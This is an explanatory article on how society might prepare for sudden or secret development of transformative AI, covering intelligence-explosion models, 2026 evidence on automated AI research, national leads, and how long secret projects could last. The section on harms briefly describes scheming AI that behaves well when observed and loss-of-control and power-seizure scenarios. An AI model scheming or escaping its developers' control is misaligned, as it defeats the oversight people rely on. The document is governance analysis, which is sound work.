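# Preparing society for the sudden or secret development of transformative AI

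## What sudden and secret AI development would mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy, security and politics about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most plans for living with it depend on people seeing it coming, as a company releases a product, the public tries it, and regulators react. That sequence could fail if a developer hides what it has built, or if the technology improves faster than outsiders can respond. Proposed preparations include disclosure laws, protection for employees who report dangers, searches for hidden data centres, emergency plans and limits on who may command the most powerful systems.

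### The terms

Many of the scenarios involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some definitions are stricter than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines AGI as a system that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, requires a system that matches the best human at every cognitive task. The difference matters in practice because a company whose AI already did most of its research could truthfully deny having AGI under the stricter definition.

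Frontier developers are organisations that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Their own staff use these models before release, and sometimes use models that are never released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define this internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They are most concerned about AI R&D automation, in which AI systems propose ideas, write training code and run experiments to produce better AI systems.

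If each improved system is also better at improving its successor, progress may keep speeding up. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Stix and colleagues illustrate how one might begin. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and that automation raises this yearly factor from 3 to 9. A year's progress would then take six months, since 9^(1/2) = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but on an exponential scale it is a doubling. A tripling would require a factor of 27, and a year's progress would take four months. If the factor stayed at 9, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. An explosion requires the factor to keep rising with each new system, and whether it would is disputed.

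Training and running AI models takes computing capacity, or compute, most of which is in specialised chips in data centres. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, so 10,000 chips that are each half as powerful make 5,000 H100-equivalents. Compute is the easiest part of an AI project for outsiders to look for because, unlike better algorithms, it needs buildings and electricity.

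### Fast and hidden are different things

Sudden development is progress too fast for outside institutions to respond in their normal time, whether or not anyone hides it. Secret development means building a transformative system while hiding its existence or abilities from the public, other states or overseers.

Even if a company published every result immediately, legislators could still fall far behind, because institutions often respond slowly to events they know about. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the announcement of its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice.

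Conversely, a government could hide a programme that progressed slowly over ten years. Keeping quiet about a product before its launch is a much weaker form of secrecy, and is already common. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and had a voice-generating system, Voice Engine, for over a year. Stix and colleagues, who collected these cases, commend the caution OpenAI showed with Voice Engine.

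Secrecy can make steady progress look sudden. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that the usefulness of AI will grow fairly continuously inside companies but arrive in jumps for everyone else. If a company's research accelerates while it keeps releasing models at the same intervals, each release will be a bigger step than the last.

Planners have to address both secret and sudden development, which need different remedies. Disclosure rules counter secrecy, but even if the news arrives on time, they achieve little when nobody has the authority to act on it. An emergency plan provides that authority, but it is useless if nobody learns that there is an emergency.

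### Three cases

In case (a), a company uses a powerful system internally without disclosing it. The public, competitors and most legislators do not know about it. Most of the company's own staff may not know either, since Stix and colleagues consider arrangements in which only selected teams or the chief executive alone would have access. The head of government may well know. AI Futures Project expects company leaders to brief the White House early, because a president who already knows the secret will see a later whistleblower as a traitor.

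A mild version of case (a) exists now. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI power and human control was widening dangerously fast. The unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which relayed the Axios report. The public therefore knows the models exist but has to rely on insiders for what they can do. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* recounts that some of the debate inside the companies is about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did so for safety would widen the gap between what it knows and what everyone else knows.

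Case (b) is a classified government project. The head of government and the security services know about it, but voters and most legislators do not. The project is kept secret to keep foreign rivals from learning about it, but they may still end up knowing more than the country's own legislature. AI Futures Project notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, even though it was kept hidden from Congress.

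Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that nuclear analogies like this one are misdirecting AI policy. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, rely on the analogy but concede that AI research has had a much more open culture than wartime physics. They suggest that a state could secretly support private companies, with the work spread over many sites, so it would not need to isolate scientists in a remote laboratory. From the outside, such a project might look like case (a).

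In case (c), a state or company hides a project in breach of an international agreement. This is hypothetical for now, because the leading AI states have no agreement that limits how capable a system anyone may build. Under such an agreement, the cheater would have to deceive the other parties and any body they had set up for verification (checking by methods that do not rely on trust). A company that cheated without its government's knowledge would have to deceive its government too. In case (a) a company can often just say nothing, but here the cheater has to lie because somebody has the right to ask. The project would probably also need undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centres that their owner has not reported to a body entitled to know about them.

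### The harms that preparation is meant to reduce

A secret project has few people to check whether its system is safe. AI Futures Project predicts that only a few dozen would be assigned to check whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They might miss signs of an approaching loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably correct them. The danger is greatest with a system that behaves well under observation while pursuing some other goal, which researchers call scheming. Models in internal use may also have weaker safeguards than public ones, according to Stix and colleagues, because developers experiment with versions that comply with every request, including harmful ones. Withholding a model from the public is therefore not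 a protection by itself, a point an Anthropic spokesperson made to Axios, according to Daily Sabah. AI Futures Project estimates, very roughly, that openness would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the safety question. A developer would have to let outside researchers use the models to get that benefit, at some risk of also informing rivals and criminals.

If the checks succeed instead, and the system does exactly what its operators ask, those few operators could hold a power that no group of their size has had before. Courts, legislatures and trade unions cannot restrain that power if they do not know about it. Coups have traditionally needed many willing participants, and Stix and colleagues warn that AI systems could let a small group manage without them. Nobody has to plan to take power from the start. A government might come to depend on one company's systems for critical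 operations until it could no longer refuse the company anything. AI Futures Project imagines leaders who made reckless decisions during the secret phase, fear a trial if they give up control, and ask their AI how to avoid one.

Institutions and citizens may also have no time to adjust. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. To illustrate, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In this compressed history, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of a bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a different and much riskier course. Decisions would be harder because research would speed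 up while people still needed to sleep and parliaments kept to their calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress, and they expect AI advisers to help with some of the decisions. But if the technology is developed in secret, the public cannot use even the short time available to prepare for it.

Finally, rival states may act rashly on suspicion. Levin and Maas compare their position to a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. A government that thinks it could reach AGI quickly with enough money will assume that its rival could too. It may then start a crash programme without knowing whether the science is ready, and be tempted to skimp on safety. This could happen even if no secret project exists, because governments would be relying on indirect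 signs, such as opaque funding for private companies, and could misread them. They can also misjudge the science. Levin and Maas cite a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, which spent about 100 million dollars a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what would now count as AGI, when the field was nowhere near it.

AI Futures Project takes a different view of this last harm. In its post, it assumes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever they are told, and that China's government will find out what is happening anyway. If so, suspicion changes little. This argument is less convincing for states that are holding back under an agreement. They could speed up in response to a false alarm, so a false alarm could do the most damage in case (c).

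### How the concern arose

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave much more attention than Good had to who would control the machines in an intelligence explosion. He asked whether a single leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

In 2020, Levin and Maas considered when a state might begin a secret sprint to build AGI. They argued that more money can greatly speed up a project only once the problem has been divided into parts that engineers can work on side by side. In 1932, the United States could not have built an atomic bomb within three years on any budget, because physicists had not yet divided the task in this way, as they had by 1942. Levin and Maas called this stage the runway, and thought a government might begin a secret sprint once AGI reached it. As a guide to the scale of spending,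 they used the peak years of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme, each of which took about 0.4% of American GDP, equivalent to some 80 billion dollars a year at the time of writing. They thought the field had most likely not yet reached the runway, partly because a secret megaproject would have set off persistent rumours and they knew of no credible ones.

Levin and Maas's belief that private companies effectively could not afford a sprint has aged badly. In 2020, no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, but OpenAI has since raised 40 billion dollars in one funding round. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* mentions that figure when considering how a company might pay for a secret project, and judges a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about.

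By 2025, much of the attention had moved from states to companies, and from building a system to using it. Stix and colleagues observed that AI was already generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, and that internal deployment appeared to have no governance. The AI Futures Project published a post whose author had once thought openness harmful because it would feed a race, but now thought secrecy was the greater danger.

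Lawyers and policy institutes took up the subject in 2026. In September, Andrš (2026) warned companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the European Union's AI Act may cover models they never release. In October, Toh (2026) called for safeguards on risky internal uses of advanced models as well as on public releases. Toh's brief, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, was written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute. The employees' warnings that Mills reported came seven weeks after the brief.

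## How quickly one project could pull ahead

A project pulls ahead of its rivals, and of the institutions that oversee it, when its AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. As AI systems improve, they take over more of the coding and experiments, but the easy ideas get used up and later improvements take more work. A short calculation shows that small differences in assumptions about these two effects can determine whether a large advance takes months or decades.

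### The feedback model

The calculation tracks software efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. It depends on one number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done on the problem doubles.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research per month, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer and progress slows down.

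The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Doublings in the first year | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.5 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 7 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 over seven years, which is about nine and a half doublings. In the example with r = 2, efficiency grows by slightly more than that in 20 months.

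A planner can compare an institution's response time with these figures to judge whether it could keep up. A regulator that notices the first doubling at month six and needs a year to act would be ready at month 18. By then, efficiency would have grown fourfold since month six if r = 1, but about 34-fold if r = 2. Waiting for clearer evidence would be risky because the three cases look much alike in the first year, and at r = 2 the remaining seven and a half doublings take less than eight months after that.

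The model cannot hold indefinitely, because at r = 2 it implies infinitely many further doublings in the three weeks after the tenth. Something has to run short before those three weeks end, but people disagree about how soon.

### Estimating the strength of the feedback

Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing the growth of efficiency in a field with the growth of the research effort behind it. If efficiency doubled six times while cumulative effort doubled five times, r would be 1.2. But AI developers were also buying more chips for experiments over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to the chips.

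Cunningham and his co-authors, economists some of whom are on the staff of the evaluation group METR, use a related measure called an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when the existing level of technology rises by 1%. Growth accelerates without extra inputs only if the elasticity is above 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, it is well below 1 when the number of researchers stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil and co-authors (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025), who reached the same conclusion for software and AI algorithms.

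The historical finding leaves open what would happen once AI did the research, so it isn't evidence against an intelligence explosion. In the simple model above, the elasticity with a fixed workforce is 1 − 1/r, which is below 1 for every positive r. Replacing the workforce with AI adds 1 to the elasticity, because a 1% gain in efficiency then also brings 1% more research. The total, 2 − 1/r, exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

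Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the current strength of this feedback, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests into one scale and is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents came into use. At that rate, a ten-point gain makes research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase needed. They call this a back-of-the-envelope result and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because the figure has been rising.

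### What the model leaves out

People may still have to do some research tasks. If a tenth of the work has to be done at human speed and the rest can't be done at the same time, the whole process can run at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone, however good the AI becomes.

The need for experiments is another limit. New training methods have to be tested on real chips, and a thousand AI researchers would have to share the same data centre to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the importance of this limit depends on whether clever research can substitute for experiments or only makes each one more useful. If it can't substitute for them, a fixed stock of chips would weaken the feedback as the AI improved. High-quality training data could also run short, although some researchers think better algorithms mostly make existing data go further.

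Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that such limits on doing work in parallel could delay runaway progress even after AI has taken over research.

Other omissions make the model underestimate how fast progress could be. It holds compute fixed, but a company whose AI improves quickly can earn more and buy more chips. A bottleneck might also come too late to prevent trouble. If progress ran at r = 2 for five doublings and then stopped, efficiency would still have risen 32-fold in 17 months.

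Finally, a project could make its software more efficient without having an AI that can do everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as scoring well on AI research benchmarks, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate alone, so a project might get very impressive results internally and still change little outside the project for a while.

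### Evidence from 2026

AI systems have quickly taken on more of the research at leading developers. The think tank report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites findings from Anthropic which suggest that, over eight months, its models became good at open-ended problems from its technical staff's work. These problems have no clear specification, so the model has to think of several approaches and choose among them.

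The same report also gives some evidence about the quality of the models' work. In one project, Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. The comparison included only two people, and progress on many research questions cannot be measured by a score. Fist and colleagues consider the evidence clearer for software engineering than for research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth running.

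A company can hand over a lot of work to AI without moving much faster. In August, the available measures gave conflicting results on whether progress had sped up at all. Anthropic's own benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up.

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with access to interviews, compute records and test results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,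 scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. However, METR's figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that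 its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR named other weaknesses, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

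Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave legislators relying on METR's judgment about the most important evidence.

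A doubling of the pace does not show that r is above 1, because the model assumes full automation on fixed chips, while people still direct the research at Anthropic and its compute is still growing. The speed-up does suggest that the 9% return Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September may already be out of date. It may also mean that a company can pass its own warning signs without declaring it. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

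Evidence about other developers is weaker. A personal blog post, *2027* by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). It also reports a prediction by chief executive Sundar Pichai that AI would speed up its development further over the next year. Such remarks are much weaker evidence than a measurement, especially when made on an earnings call, as Pichai's was.

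### From a lead in months to a gap in ability

Newspapers and politicians usually measure a lead in time. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months. Most Chinese companies release their best models for anyone to download, so these estimates also show roughly how far such open-weight models trail the frontier.

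A lead of this length gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. If the leader moves at 1.9 times the old pace, it makes as much progress in six and a half months as it used to make in a year.

The same head start can be decisive or almost worthless, depending on r. Suppose a follower goes through the doublings in the earlier example exactly six and a half months behind the leader. At r = 1, the leader's software is always about twice as efficient. At r = 2, progress keeps accelerating and the gap grows. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, the follower has only just finished its third, and the leader's software is more than 100 times as efficient. At r = 0.7, the leader's advantage has shrunk to about 5% by its tenth doubling.

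The lag could also change. China has about a sixteenth of America's AI computing power, and researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that, based on compute alone, its models would be about 13 months behind America's. The actual lag is shorter, in large part because of distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the report by Fist and colleagues, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap.

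A developer that used its best system only internally could lengthen its lead as well as hide it, because followers can distill a stronger model only if they can query it. Without distillation, the lag might grow back towards 13 months. At r = 2, a follower that far behind would have completed little more than one doubling when the leader completed its tenth.

Unreleased models also make leads hard to measure. The six-and-a-half-month figure compares public models, but METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. Rivals may have unreleased models too. A company could be well ahead of its closest American competitor, or slightly behind, without either knowing.

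Theft could erase a lead much faster than research could. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, warns that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI able to replace human researchers, and perhaps the AI itself. The thief would still need chips to run it. In the simple model, a project with a perfect copy of the leader's software but half the compute takes twice as long to complete each doubling.

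### Forecasts and what divides them

In many recent forecasts, AI takes over AI research within a few years. OpenAI aims to have a true automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that the company might be one or two years from having one generation of AI build the next by itself. A simple METR model from February, which Fist and colleagues cite, projected more conservatively that AI would automate over 99% of AI research tasks in 2032.

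After METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues all came to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their reasoning starts with the part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a pace about 1.7 times the historical one, which matches their figure. They then extended trends in Anthropic's figures on how far AI had automated its research tasks, which pointed to late 2027, and in employees' reported productivity, which pointed to mid-2028. They also ran their own forecasting model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median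 of February 2027. This last result deserves caution because it comes from simulations that were unlikely under the model itself. Even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 below 4%.

The group's forecast dates have moved a long way in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, pushed the group's forecast for fully automated coding back by about three to five years. By the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The shift to 2027 came less than three months later. It is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but swings this large make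 any single date a poor basis for a plan.

Others read the same report differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to news they should have expected from the companies' own statements. He also cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, but stressed that AI's abilities remained uneven and that it could still fail at common sense.

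Some of this disagreement is over definitions. An AI that can run a research laboratory might still be unable to replace every office worker, so a forecaster can expect the first ability in 2027 and the second much later. Forecasters also disagree about whether progress on tasks with clear answers will carry over to judging which research is worth doing and to messy work outside the laboratory.

The deepest disagreement is over whether bottlenecks will slow research. The doubling of pace that METR found could level off if chips, data or human judgment soon hold research back, or it could be an early stage of a much larger speedup if they don't. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting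 the conclusion.

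## How long a project could stay secret

A project that pulls ahead quickly may not need to stay secret for long. In the earlier example with r = 2, nearly eight of the ten doublings happen in the nine months before the tenth. A developer that hid its work for only those nine months would end up with software more than 200 times as efficient as at the start. Hagen (2022) similarly argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that many conspiracies succeed even though the truth comes out later, because the secret only has to last until the conspirators have what they want.

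### What could give a project away

Staff are the most obvious risk to a project's secrecy, since they talk to friends, change jobs and sometimes go to the press. In 2018, Google employees helped expose Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. AI Futures Project expects secret AGI research to involve fewer people than either of those projects.

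A secret project that raises money from investors would have to tell them something about its plans. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives a rough guess of $70 million to $2 trillion for the cost of an intelligence explosion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have funded projects of that size before, including the $54 billion Gorgon gas development in Australia, but they knew what they were buying. A company could avoid investors' questions by funding the project from sales of its weaker models. A government could pay more easily, although according to the post, public funding would probably bring some official scrutiny.

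Chips and electricity are much harder to hide. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that the United States could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if the government pooled most of the country's AI chips and spent as large a share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. That spending would come to 122 to 244 billion dollars a year. (They put Apollo's peak at 0.8% of GDP, twice the share that Levin and Maas used.) The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average.

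Nobody could conceal that many machines, but a developer might conceal what they were used for. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a data centre answering customers' questions looks much like one running AI researchers, and that most of the construction would happen before the intelligence explosion began. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think states can probably see much of each other's AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

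Companies that sell products have reasons to be open. Successful products attract recruits and investors, and some founders enjoy launching them. A company that stopped improving its products would lose these advantages, and people would ask why. It might also need its customers' data for training. AI Futures Project concedes that a system that learned from millions of live conversations would be hard to hide, but expects secrecy to be feasible if AGI arrives within a few years.

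Finally, the project would have to keep out foreign spies. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that AI laboratories were "basically handing the key secrets for AGI to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Companies also leak information by accident. In March 2026, Anthropic left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model. Days later it leaked the source code of its coding tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

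A project has less reason to hide from its own public if foreign governments will find out anyway, but its leaders may fear opponents at home just as much. According to AI Futures Project, the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress would cut its funding. A company might also want to avoid being nationalised or ordered to stop. Tighter security against spies would also keep information from the public, whether or not anyone intended that.

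### Fewer people who have to know

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that far fewer people would need to know about an intelligence explosion than about earlier projects of the same size, because AI would do most of the work. A very small team of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers. This is the paper's reply to the usual objection that somebody would reveal such a large secret.

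The post describes a hypothetical secret military project in North Korea whose researchers cannot leave the site and whose superiors monitor every conversation. Such rules are expensive to impose on people and make them less productive. Imposing them on AI systems would cost little, because the systems cannot go home, have no legal rights and leave a complete record of what they read and write. The developer could also use AI to monitor its remaining human staff.

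This argument applies better to researchers than to the suppliers, financiers, security staff and officials who would also learn something. AI workers may not keep the secret either. AI Futures Project leaves open whether an AI should alert the public or the government when its own developers seem to have become corrupt. If a developer decided that its AIs should do so, it would have thousands of potential whistleblowers. One reviewer of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubted that a company would reorganise itself so drastically against its employees' wishes. The author thought this reasonable, but expected that senior leaders could do it if they wanted to.

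In the comments, a reader objected that the scenario seemed to require a sudden jump in ability, with a sudden jump in profits to justify the investment. The author replied that only outsiders would see a jump. The reader was not fully persuaded, and still thought that slow, predictable acceleration would not feel sudden to anyone and that a cleverer AI is often only slightly more useful.

The reader also thought that competition would reduce the rewards of secrecy, since cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. The author replied that competition had not stopped companies from investing heavily so far, and that the argument would hold even if three companies had intelligence explosions at once. The reader pointed out that having few contenders would make the problem easier, because governments would know which companies to police.

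This reader considered the evidence so far "quite positive", meaning that companies had mostly been open. According to the 2025 post, companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. That evidence is weaker now that METR has found three unreleased models at one company and employees have told Mills about a wide gap between internal and public models.

### From first use to announcement

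Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Futures Project post, guessed in April 2025 that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears about it. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to keep it secret for longer.

A model is unreleased if the public cannot use it, and undisclosed if the public does not know about it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. For the last five weeks of that period, GPT-4 was undisclosed but already released, because Microsoft was running it in the Bing search engine without saying so.

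Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public found out 30 days later through publicly accessible files, and Fortune (2026) reported that selected customers were already testing the model. On 7 April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described the model's abilities in detail, but the company still withheld it from general release. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public entirely. He explains that anyone with access could have used it to find unknown security flaws in nearly all the world's software.

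In October 2026, OpenAI similarly published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Outsiders could judge the proofs but not test what else the model could do.

GPT-4's seven months fall within Kokotajlo's range, and Mythos's six weeks from internal use to announcement are below it. The two figures aren't quite comparable because the first is counted from the end of training and the second from the first internal use of an early version. Any list of such gaps is also biased towards short ones because it can't include models that are still undisclosed.

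### A simple model of leaks

Suppose n people know a secret and each has a probability p of leaking it in any year. If they act independently, the probability that no one leaks it for t years is (1 − p)^(nt). The exponent is the number of person-years, so doubling the staff lowers this probability as much as doubling the time.

The table uses a leak rate of 0.1% a year, which is only an illustration.

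| People who know | Secret lasts nine months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 95% | 78% |
| 300 | 80% | 74% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 37% | 0.7% |

At this rate, a secret has an even chance of lasting about 700 person-years, which is just over eight months for 1,000 people or 14 years for 50. If AI labour let a company cut the number of insiders from 1,000 to 50, its chance of keeping the secret for a year would rise from 37% to 95%.

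### What known leaks suggest about the rate

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate p from three real scandals. The first was PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin was known to cure it. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst exposed six years after the bureau learned of the problem.

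Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He estimated that 30,000, 6,700 and 500 people might have known the three secrets, and divided the risk among them. This gave leak rates from 0.0004% to 0.0245% per person per year, all well below the 0.1% in the table.

At the lowest leak rate in Grimes's model, 1,000 people would have a 99.6% chance of keeping a secret for a year and a 96% chance of keeping it for ten. Grimes concluded that large conspiracies soon fail, but he was mainly interested in imaginary ones, such as a faked moon landing, which he assumed would involve 411,000 people. His model gives no reason to expect that a few hundred people would fail to keep a secret for a few months.

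However, the lowest rate depends on a very large headcount. The PRISM estimate counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), 30,000 people. If only 300 of them had understood the programme, the same six years would imply a rate a hundred times as high, about 0.04%. Applying Grimes's lowest rate to 50 insiders who all know what they are building would therefore be a mistake.

Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts, to be generous to the conspirators. Hagen objects that the size of an institution is almost no guide to how many people in it could discover a particular secret. He also points to an error in the opposite direction, since Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, and including those that never did would lower his estimated leak rate. Grimes acknowledges this bias but thinks his large headcounts outweigh it, which nobody can check because the undiscovered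 secrets can't be counted.

Grimes's formula also has a mathematical problem. He uses the probability that at least one person leaks in a year as the average number of leaks per year, which can then never exceed one. By his formula, even a million conspirators would have about a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a year. The magazine Little Atoms reported that several statisticians thought his mathematics was wrong. His *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations for groups that change in size but kept this limit. The limit makes little difference for small groups, where his formula and the simple one nearly agree.

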